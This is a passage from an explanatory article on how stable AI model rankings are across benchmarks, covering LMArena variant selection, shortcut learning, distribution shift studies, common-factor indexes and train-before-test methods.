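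The bonus is larger when there are fewer votes. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and it received ratings of 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. At that precision, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high. That is far below 100 but more than the 18 points that separated Gemini 4 Argon from Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. New votes after a model's release gradually remove the bonus. For companies that had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena said it planned to mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 such votes were in.

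New votes do not remove real differences between variants. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them, though part of that gap may also be noise. LMArena considers it good that companies can find their best model this way. It is good for users whose prompts and tastes resemble those of Arena's voters, but other users may be better off with the lower-scoring variant.

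Singh and colleagues tested this by training three versions of a small model, replacing part of the usual training data with Arena data. They then used ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts with an AI judge, to compare each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

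The version without Arena data came last on ArenaHard and first on MMLU, although its MMLU lead over the 70% version was small. LMArena replied that ArenaHard involves no human votes, so the experiment doesn't establish how much a model would gain on Arena itself. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but Arena users repeated 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts word for word in January 2025, so a company that has one month's prompts has already seen some of the next month's.

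### A shortcut that works on the test

New questions reveal contamination and lucky selection, but they can't reveal a *shortcut*, a cue that usually appears with the right answer but isn't the reason for it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of photos in which cows are mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand. A model trained on them might label any animal on grass a cow.

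Suppose model S (for shortcut) looks only at the background, which matches the animal in 95% of the test photos. Model C (for content, and unrelated to the earlier model C) looks at the animal and is right 85% of the time everywhere. If $q$ is the share of photos whose background matches, their accuracies are

$$S: q, \qquad C: 0.85.$$

S scores 95% on the test, and the other model scores 85%. S is also more accurate on new photos from the same source, because $q$ is still 95%, and a larger test would only make this result more certain. But S is less accurate than the other model wherever the background matches in fewer than 85% of cases. For example, S is right half the time on a farm where half of the cows stand on sand.

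The arithmetic is the same as for the routine and dangerous questions in the earlier example. C gets 85% of the photos with a mismatched background right and S gets none of them right, but these photos make up only 5% of the test, so they hardly affect the average. A tester who scored them separately would see the problem, but would first have to suspect the background, and many shortcuts are much harder to notice than a lawn in the background.

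### Rebuilding two famous tests

If overfitting had decided the rankings on popular tests, new questions would scramble them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photos on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. They took new photos from the same sources, followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could, and retested models from a decade of research. Here are some of the results:

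| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
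| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

All the models scored lower on the new photos, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed. The top model on ImageNet did change, though the old and new top models scored within a tenth of a point of each other on the new photos.

A drop in accuracy can come from chance in which new photos were drawn, from overfitting to the old photos, or from a real difference between the two sets. Chance explains about one percentage point at most, since the new ImageNet test has 10,000 photos. Overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, because developers had tuned them longest against the same photos, but those models tended to lose the fewest points. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new photos were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of their candidate photos,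 the models scored almost as high as they had on the original ImageNet test.

### Accuracy on the line

The new photos were meant to resemble the old ones. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked at larger changes, such as artificial fog, satellite images from later years, and wildlife cameras in new places. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on data like its training data against its accuracy on the changed data. In most cases the points fell close to a straight line.

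The line is straightest on a *probit scale*, which replaces each accuracy with the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each additional percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors.

The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy on the changed data that the line accounts for:

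| Change in the data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rebuilt test | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 photos with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet, rebuilt test | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

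The probit scale also weakens one of Recht and colleagues' arguments, that the best models held up better than the rest. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points and one of the weaker ones lost 12.5, but in probit units both lost about 0.45. The other CIFAR-10 models in their main table lost between 0.42 and 0.48, so the best models held up about as well as the rest. If overfitting explained their lead, they would have held up worse. Slightly harder photos would produce a roughly equal loss for every model.

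A high $R^2$ doesn't guarantee that the leader stays in first place. Even with an $R^2$ of 0.99, a model's typical distance from the line is a tenth of the standard deviation of accuracies on the changed data. If that standard deviation is 10 points, the typical distance is one point, which is enough to reorder models half a point apart. The line is therefore good evidence that the rough order is stable, but much weaker evidence about the top few places.

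Miller and colleagues also proved that a line must appear in a simple case. There are two classes of data, each a bell-shaped cloud of points in $d$ dimensions with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a model separates them with a flat boundary. The change in the data multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their width by $\gamma$, then moves the clouds by an amount $\beta$ in a random direction. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

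$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})\right| \le \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transformation. When there are many dimensions, the right-hand side is close to zero and the models lie almost exactly on a line.

The proof requires the random direction to be independent of the models. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction almost never lines up with the cue a model relies on. The theorem doesn't cover a change that swapped the backgrounds of cows and camels, because that would change model S's cue directly.

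### Checking for the line without labels

To find out whether a line holds for new data, testers normally need the correct answers, which are often expensive to get. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a cheaper check. They ran pairs of neural networks on the old and new data and counted how often the two gave the same answer, which requires no labels at all. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement also followed one, with nearly the same slope:

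| Change in the data | $R^2$ for accuracy | $R^2$ for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, rebuilt test | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 |

A hospital could therefore run several candidate models on its own unlabelled scans before trusting a published ranking. If agreement follows a line, the method also estimates each model's accuracy on the new data, with an average error of two points or less. The pattern held across more than 20 benchmarks, but only for neural networks, and nobody has fully explained it. It could fail if all the candidates used the same shortcut. For example, two copies of model S always agree, even where both are wrong half the time.

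### When a better test score goes with worse results

The tissue samples in the last row come from Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting breast cancer that has spread. The shifted test uses samples from a hospital left out of the training data, and hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue. Miller and colleagues report that models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on the new one.

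In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this kind of problem *underspecification*. Training rewards a model for good answers on data like the training data, and many different models give equally good ones. These models may rely on different features, and even the random numbers used at the start of training can determine which features a model uses. The models' test scores are nearly equal, so their ranking can't be used to predict which will work in the new hospital.

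Underspecification makes the test score uninformative. The score can also be misleading. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) showed this with the same tissue samples in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting point and retrained the last layer of each many times, for between one and ten rounds. For nearly every network, the retrained versions that did better on the familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. The differences in test accuracy were tiny, so they also used a method that trains versions to rely on different features. This produced a much wider range of results and made the downward trend obvious, though there was an upward trend among weaker versions.

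They found such inverse patterns in four of five other datasets. One is Waterbirds, a set of bird photos where the background is a shortcut, much as it is for model S. They also explain how earlier studies could have missed the pattern. When they kept only the versions trained for ten rounds and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared and the points formed a vertical line.

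Errors in the training labels can have the same effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to classify handwritten digits by whether they were less than 5, and colored the digits so that color was a shortcut. They also mislabeled some of the training images and trained each network until it had memorized all the labels. With 0% or 15% wrong labels, networks with better test scores also did better on images where color was less reliable. With 20% or 25% wrong labels, networks with better test scores did worse on those images, and every network was right on less than half of them.

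A network can't learn a wrong label from the shape of the digit, so it has to memorize irrelevant details. More training data can make this worse, because the same error rate produces more wrong labels to memorize. In a second experiment, with over 400 models and satellite images, the inverse pattern appeared only when the labels were noisy and the networks had memorized them completely. Stopping training earlier restored a positive trend. Sanyal and colleagues deliberately added the shortcuts and wrong labels to the data, and used a noise level of 50% in the satellite experiment. Their work therefore shows how a reversal can arise, but not how often it does.

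### What separates the two groups of results

Extending the example with S and C can produce both patterns. Suppose a model relies on the background in a random share of cases and on the animal in the rest. The background matches the animal in 95% of the test photos and in 50% of the photos a user takes.

| Goes by the background | Accuracy when it goes by the animal | Test | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
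| Half the time | 70% | 82.5% | 60% |
| Half the time | 80% | 87.5% | 65% |
| Half the time | 90% | 92.5% | 70% |
| Never | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Half the time | 85% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Always | 85% | 95% | 50% |

The top three models differ in skill but use the shortcut equally often, so they all lose 22.5 points after the data change and stay in the same order. The bottom three are equally skilled but differ in how often they use the shortcut, so their order reverses. Whether a ranking stays the same therefore depends partly on whether its models differ in skill or in shortcut use.

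This fits the studies fairly well. Miller and colleagues compared models that differ greatly in skill, with many designs, sizes and amounts of training data. Teney and colleagues compared versions of the same network that they had deliberately made to rely on different features. The two groups agree about the tissue samples, which Miller and colleagues list as an exception to their rule. A typical leaderboard is probably more like Miller's collection as a whole, but its top few models may be nearly equal in skill, and then differences in their use of shortcuts could decide the order.

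Whether the models keep their order also depends on how the change affects the shortcut. If the background still matches in 90% of the user's photos, the bottom three models score 85%, 87.5% and 90% in use. That is the same order as on the test, even though they differ only in their use of the shortcut. The order reverses only when the background matches in fewer than 85% of the photos. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al.) states more generally that the misleading cue has to reverse or become weak enough in the new data.

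Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude that most popular benchmarks for distribution shift don't meet this condition. On those benchmarks, accuracy on the line is no evidence that models avoid shortcuts, because the benchmarks never make the shortcuts fail. This is a good argument against using them to certify robustness, but a weaker one against the claim that rankings are usually stable. Several of these datasets come from real satellites and wildlife cameras, and if real changes rarely reverse a cue, users will rarely see rankings reverse either. Nobody knows how often real changes reverse a cue.

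A trend line for a whole dataset can also hide groups of examples where the trend reverses. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for groups on which models with better test scores did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the changed data. A search like this is bound to find something, since anyone can collect the examples that the best model got wrong. The finding is important only if the groups correspond to something a user might encounter, such as all the photos from one camera. Salaudeen and colleagues describe the groups as semantically coherent, which is some evidence that they do.

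### Which version of a model to compare

Training a model produces many versions, with different settings or after different numbers of training rounds, and researchers usually report just one. Suppose two training methods each produce both S and C. A team using the first method picks the version most accurate on photos like the training photos, and gets S. A team using the second picks the version most accurate on a few photos from the new location, and gets C. In a place where the background matches half the time, the second method seems better, with 85% accuracy against 50%, although the methods are equally good.

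This is why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, regard a training method as incomplete until its inventors say how to choose a version of the model. They compared nine methods, most of them meant to help models cope with new kinds of data, on seven groups of datasets using three selection rules. When they implemented everything carefully, ordinary training, which minimizes the average error on the training data, did as well as the best of the others. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) likewise attributes most of the earlier gains to inconsistent testing.

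However, using the same selection rule for every team can still bias the comparison. If every team picks its version by accuracy on familiar data, every team that has both S and C picks S, and the comparison leaves out the versions that would do best in a new place. Teney and colleagues object to common practice for this reason. Picking by accuracy on the new data avoids the problem, but it requires labelled examples from the new place. Many users don't have these, so a method that wins under that rule may be no use to them.

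### Language models

Language models differ from these image classifiers in a way that makes a single line less likely. The classifiers mostly learned from the same photos, so "data like the training data" meant the same thing for all of them. AI companies train language models on different and largely secret collections of text, and a test may have leaked into one collection and not another. Miller and colleagues found that other training data can move a model off the line. Models that had learned only from ImageNet, for example, lost less accuracy between the old and rebuilt CIFAR-10 tests than models trained on CIFAR-10. When two groups of models follow different lines, each group can stay in order while members of different groups change places. (Fine-tuning all models on the same task before testing them would reduce such differences.)

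Older language systems showed both patterns. Miller and colleagues cite a rebuilt version of SQuAD, a reading test, on which scores closely tracked those on the original. Teney and colleagues cite copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds. The copies scored about the same on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, but their scores varied widely on a test designed to defeat shortcuts. Three other tests of the same skill showed an inverse pattern.

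For newer models, there is good evidence that clear leads survive a change of wording. In *Measured or Real?* (2026), researchers gave 15 language models multiple-choice questions in four wordings. They used two wordings to decide which pairs of models had a clear order, then checked those pairs on the other two, for each of the six ways to split the wordings:

| Test | Clear orders, out of 630 | Reversed on the other wordings |
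|---|---|---|
| ARC | 555 | 2.0% |
| HellaSwag | 257 | 1.6% |
| MMLU | 251 | 2.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 261 | 5.0% |

Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so six splits give 630 comparisons. Changing the order of the answer options reversed almost none of them. But on three of the four tests, about 60% of the comparisons had no clear order to begin with. Each model's range of plausible ranks also transferred poorly. All 15 models stayed within their ranges for at most two of the six splits.

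*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) examined a larger change, comparing rankings on translated versions of MMLU with rankings on tests originally written in the same language. For three of these tests, in Swedish, Estonian and Lithuanian, Kendall's tau was between 0.87 and 0.89, and the top five models were the same. For another Swedish test, on facts about Sweden, tau was only 0.51. The translated test is apparently reliable for choosing a model for general use in Swedish, but probably not for choosing one for a Swedish local authority.

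A reworded question has the same answer, so a model that memorized the original may still benefit. The native tests are a better check for contamination because their questions don't come from MMLU, and on three of them the models' order stayed largely the same. None of these studies repeats what Recht and colleagues did for images, which would require writing new questions of exactly the same kind and testing dozens of current models on them.

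Even a leaderboard that constantly collects new data can be affected by distribution shift. Singh and colleagues report that the share of Arena prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to voters, so those models' ratings reflect earlier prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through, while the mix of tasks was changing, produced a completely different ranking of all four.

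## Statistical evidence for one common ranking of capability

The studies described so far mostly change one criterion and check whether the ranking of models changes. Other researchers analyze a large table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and find that models that score high on one benchmark usually score high on most of the others. If a single ability fully determined all the scores, every benchmark would rank the models in the same order, and majority cycles between metrics couldn't occur.

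### How to find a common factor

The usual method is *principal component analysis*. Suppose four models have these scores:

| Model | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| K | 20 | 20 |
| L | 50 | 50 |
| M | 80 | 82 |
| N | 82 | 80 |

The analysis first subtracts each benchmark's average, here 58, so that only differences between models count. It then plots each model as a point, with one axis per benchmark, and finds the line along which the points are most spread out, called the *first component*. Here the line is diagonal, so a model's position on it depends on the sum of its two scores. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures the remaining variation, here the disagreement about M and N.

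The *variance explained* by a component is the share of the total squared distance from the center that lies along it. In this example the squared distances add up to 5,136, and 5,132 of that lies along the first component, so it explains 99.9% of the variance. But the best model still differs between the two benchmarks, and the first component can't show whether M or N is better because they have the same total.

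Nearly all the variance comes from the large differences between K, L and the top two. A high percentage therefore means that models far apart on the first component will probably keep their order from one benchmark to another, but it is very weak evidence about the order of models that are close together. Without K and L, the correlation between the two benchmarks falls from 0.998 to −1.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that one component explained 95.25% of the variance in accuracy. But two of the benchmarks, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, ranked the same ten models differently even when testing the same skill. Their rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.29 for scoring software vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying who carried out an attack. The two benchmarks extract and score answers differently, which may explain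 part of the disagreement.

Much of the recent work on language models builds on a 2024 paper by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto. They reduced models' scores on a fixed set of standard benchmarks to a few components, then used these to predict performance on other tasks, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) explain in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. The first component seemed to reflect general capability, the second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

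Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found a single dominant factor that explained 85% of the variance among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. The number of factors seems to depend partly on which models and benchmarks are included.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organization Epoch AI uses a common factor to rank models in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Most models have taken only some of the tests, so a plain average would reward a model for skipping the hard ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how the index avoids this. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and assume that

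$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark, sets the scale with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The formula predicts a WinoGrande score of about 93% for GPT-5, which has a capability of 2.65, and about 83% for GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60. A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores, so the index, like Arena's ratings, can rank two models that have no test in common.

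Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The formula accounted for 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The estimated capabilities also matched METR's time horizons well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85 on a logarithmic scale, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks with enough data.

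However, the formula assumes a common ranking instead of testing for one. As long as the slopes are positive, a model with higher capability gets a higher predicted score on every benchmark. The method would therefore produce a single ranking even from a table full of rank reversals. The evidence for a common ranking is how well the formula fits the actual scores, and some of the formula's errors follow a pattern. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which named its second component "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

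The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, although the questions and answers would be the same. They also say that their benchmarks probably lean toward subjects such as mathematics and reasoning. Whether safety scores follow the same factor is a separate question.

The public version of the index had 41 benchmarks in June 2026. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. These are some of the values that Epoch AI listed in early September 2026, before it added GPT-6 Astra:

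| Model | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 152.5 to 157.1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |

The index clearly orders models from different years, and few people would expect a sensible general test to put GPT-4o above any of the others. But it hardly separates the first four models, whose scores are within 1.4 points of each other and have intervals that extend about 3 points each way. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 1.4 points is about five weeks of progress.

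Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics, and has said it plans to let users choose their own benchmarks. The separate indexes and the planned feature are useful only if the ranking depends to some extent on which benchmarks are used.

### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

If one or two factors determine most scores, a few of a model's results should be enough to predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this on 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Their table, from May 2026, includes models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but it has scores for only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs. Most scores come from AI companies' own materials, and the companies may have run the benchmarks with different settings.

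The method predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's general level and the benchmark's general level, then adds a correction based on two factors to allow for some models doing unusually well on some types of benchmark. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, the median prediction error was 4.6 points. In a separate test with a similar method, using two factors gave smaller errors than using one factor or three or more.

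They interpret the first factor as general capability. When only the scores reported by companies and testers were counted, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with this factor. This is good evidence that roughly the same models score well on most benchmarks. The second factor separates benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for web research and competition mathematics.

The paper's claim that two factors explain more than 90% of the variance is weaker evidence, because it comes from small parts of the table with no missing scores, ranging from 4 benchmarks and 42 models to 13 benchmarks and 6 models. After subtracting the averages, six models can differ in at most five independent directions, so two components would explain at least 40% of the variance even if the scores were random.

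Zeng and Papailiopoulos also checked how often the predictions put two models in the right order on a benchmark:

| Pairs included | Right order | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All except ties | 83.8% | 589,830 |
| At least 2 points apart | 88.0% | 531,498 |
| At least 5 points apart | 92.1% | 454,090 |

These figures imply that the method was correct for only 56% of the pairs less than 5 points apart, barely better than chance. This is a rough estimate because the published percentages are medians over benchmarks. The method is therefore useful for ruling out clearly weaker models, but someone choosing between models with similar scores still has to run the test.

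Some of the paper's other results look better than they are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 newer models using only data from older models and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points when five of these scores were revealed and 2.57 when ten were. But they counted the revealed scores as predictions with no error. For a model with 21 known scores, revealing ten would make ten of the 21 errors zero however good the method was. The 4.6-point figure doesn't have this problem.

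### Training every model before the test

A model can do badly on a benchmark because it lacks the ability or because it has had little practice with that kind of question. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove the effect of practice by fine-tuning every model on the benchmark's own training questions before testing it. They did this for 61 models on 24 benchmarks, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. The rankings then agreed much better:

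| | As released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Average tau between NQ-Open, a trivia test, and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Variance explained by the first component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

The average tau of 0.52 means about 24% of model pairs change order between two benchmarks, and 0.76 means about 12% do. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual tests.

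This supports Hardt's broader argument that model rankings replicate even when scores do not. Zhang and colleagues cite the stable ranking of models on ImageNet. They argue that language model rankings lost this stability because companies prepare their models differently for different tests, and that preparing the models equally restores most of it.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning creates the agreement instead of revealing it. They ranked models before fine-tuning by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and compared this ranking with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. For models not trained to follow instructions, the rankings were similar, with an average tau of 0.78, so the common ranking seems to reflect something these models had before fine-tuning. For instruction-trained models, tau was only 0.51, so the check is less convincing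 for the kind of model most people use.

*Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) found the opposite. After fine-tuning, its models' scores on the language benchmark GLUE no longer followed their original perplexity ranking, apparently because fine-tuning could overwrite or make up for the differences between them. Both results could be right if those models were closer in ability than the ones Zhang and colleagues tested, which range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. A little fine-tuning is unlikely to close the gap between two models when one is 200 times larger than the other.

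The results may also not extend to the largest models, since none of the 61 models had more than 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks where fine-tuning went wrong, for example because over a fifth of the models didn't improve. Excluding these benchmarks is reasonable if the aim is to equalize preparation, but it may make the method look more reliable than it would be on a new benchmark.

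### A version without a training set

Many newer benchmarks have no training questions, and the choice of substitute can make a big difference. Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, they propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer:

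1. Train the model by reinforcement learning on that one question, so that it learns the format of the task.
2. Have it answer each of the benchmark's other questions several times, treat its most common answer as correct, and reward it for giving that answer.

The models ranked very differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, before this training, but their rankings were much more similar afterward. Rankings on GSM8K and a close variant of it already agreed, and continued to do so. The method trains models on the test questions, though without the answers. To check for overfitting, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of a test and found almost the same accuracy on both halves.

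They also applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and several versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. Those versions originally led the base model by 27 points on average. After equal preparation, the lead almost disappeared for all of them except DeepSeek-R1-Distill. Equal preparation can therefore show that many models are nearly tied, but this doesn't help decide which of them to rank first.

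### Potential and performance as released

Suppose one model scores 60% as released and 80% after fine-tuning, while another scores 70% and 75%. A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own data should probably pick the first, while someone who wants to use a chatbot as released should pick the second. Training the models equally before testing them makes the benchmarks agree more, but it does so by measuring potential instead of current performance.

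Zhang and colleagues accept this, and recommend comparing models' potential in addition to ordinary testing. LM-Harmony, a leaderboard that uses their approach, is likewise described as a ranking of potential. It can't easily cover every commercial model, because some companies make it difficult for outsiders to fine-tune their models.

Ranking by potential may also give developers less reason to prepare for particular tests. *Leaderboard Incentives* models the competition between developers as a game. Under current rules, the game has no Nash equilibrium, so whatever strategies developers choose, at least one of them could gain by changing only its own. If evaluators fine-tune every model before the test, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the models are ranked by their underlying quality. This argument for the method is theoretical and relies on each model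 having a single underlying quality.

### How much the leaders agree

Most of the evidence for a common ranking comes from models that differ widely in capability. Scores on Epoch AI's list range from 54 points to 162. But people choosing a model usually compare only the best few, and a correlation across all the models can be much higher than the correlation among those few.

To see how much higher, suppose that scores on two benchmarks, $x$ and $y$, both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $r$. If the relationship is a straight line, then $y = rx + e$, where $e$ is the part of $y$ that $x$ doesn't predict and has variance $1-r^2$. Now look only at a top group whose scores on $x$ have a standard deviation of $u$. If $e$ varies as much in this group as elsewhere, the covariance between $x$ and $y$ is $ru^2$ and the variance of $y$ is $r^2u^2+1-r^2$. The correlation within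 the group is therefore

$$r_{\text{top}} = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}.$$

With a correlation of 0.95 overall and a top group with one fifth of the spread,

$$r_{\text{top}} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{\sqrt{1-0.9025+0.0361}} = \frac{0.19}{0.3655} \approx 0.52.$$

If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation can also be converted into the share of pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order:

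| Spread of the group, compared with all models | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.95 | 90% |
| One half | 0.84 | 81% |
| One fifth | 0.52 | 67% |
| One tenth | 0.29 | 59% |

Two benchmarks that agree on nine out of ten pairs of models overall might therefore agree on only two out of three pairs among the leading models. The second figure is calculated rather than measured, and the real agreement would be higher if the benchmarks disagreed mostly about weak models. Comparing their rankings of the leading models separately would show the real figure.

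Some recent comparisons suggest a common ranking. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical data tables, shares 13 models with a general benchmark of the same kind. The two rankings had a tau of 0.77, meaning they ordered 69 of the 78 pairs of models the same way, and the same five models led both. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in companies, compared its ranking of 12 models with their ranking on real changes. The rank correlation was 0.92, and again the same five models led both. But the model ranked second on the benchmark was fifth on the real changes, where the models ranked fourth to eighth were almost tied. Without two cases involving American banks, the correlation fell to 0.73.

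Even when the same group of models leads under different criteria, it may not include one that is best under all of them. In a 2023 competition to fine-tune language models with limited computing resources, the overall winner had the top score in only one of eight test scenarios, according to *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* (2025).

The common ranking may also not match what users prefer. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, compared a ranking by average score on five benchmarks with a ranking by helpfulness. Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the correlation was only 0.15. It rose to 0.33 when they lowered the cutoff to 30 billion. The formula predicts a rise, but both correlations have wide margins of error.

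Gutierrez and colleagues gave benchmark questions different weights, learned from other models. For the largest models, this raised the correlation between benchmark scores and helpfulness ratings from 0.15 to 0.71, so the benchmarks contained much information about helpfulness that a plain average missed. However, the ratings came from a reward model, an AI trained to imitate people's judgments. With another reward model, the correlation reached only 0.33 even after reweighting.

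## Safety tests compared on the same models

A model's score on one capability benchmark predicts its score on another fairly well. Studies that ran several safety tests on the same models mostly found much weaker agreement between the tests, and some found none.

### Ten audits of gender bias

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias audit tools on ten frontier models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. They rebuilt all ten tools in one program and reached all the models through one service, so that the tool would be the main thing that varied. Each tool has 12 to 40 questions that test whether a model links occupations with men or women.

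The questions in BBQ and BiasAsker, two of the best-known tools, are so direct about stereotypes that the models nearly always gave a neutral answer. The other eight tools could distinguish between the models. In the table, a positive score means the models favored men or followed the stereotype, and a negative score means they favored women. Reliability is the expected correlation between the models' scores on one set of questions and their scores on a new set of the same size.

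| Tool | What the model does | Average score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes imaginary people | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers a survey about work | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about people | 0.00 | None |
| BOLD | Writes freely about a subject | −0.04 | None |
| Reference Letters | Writes references | −0.04 | None |
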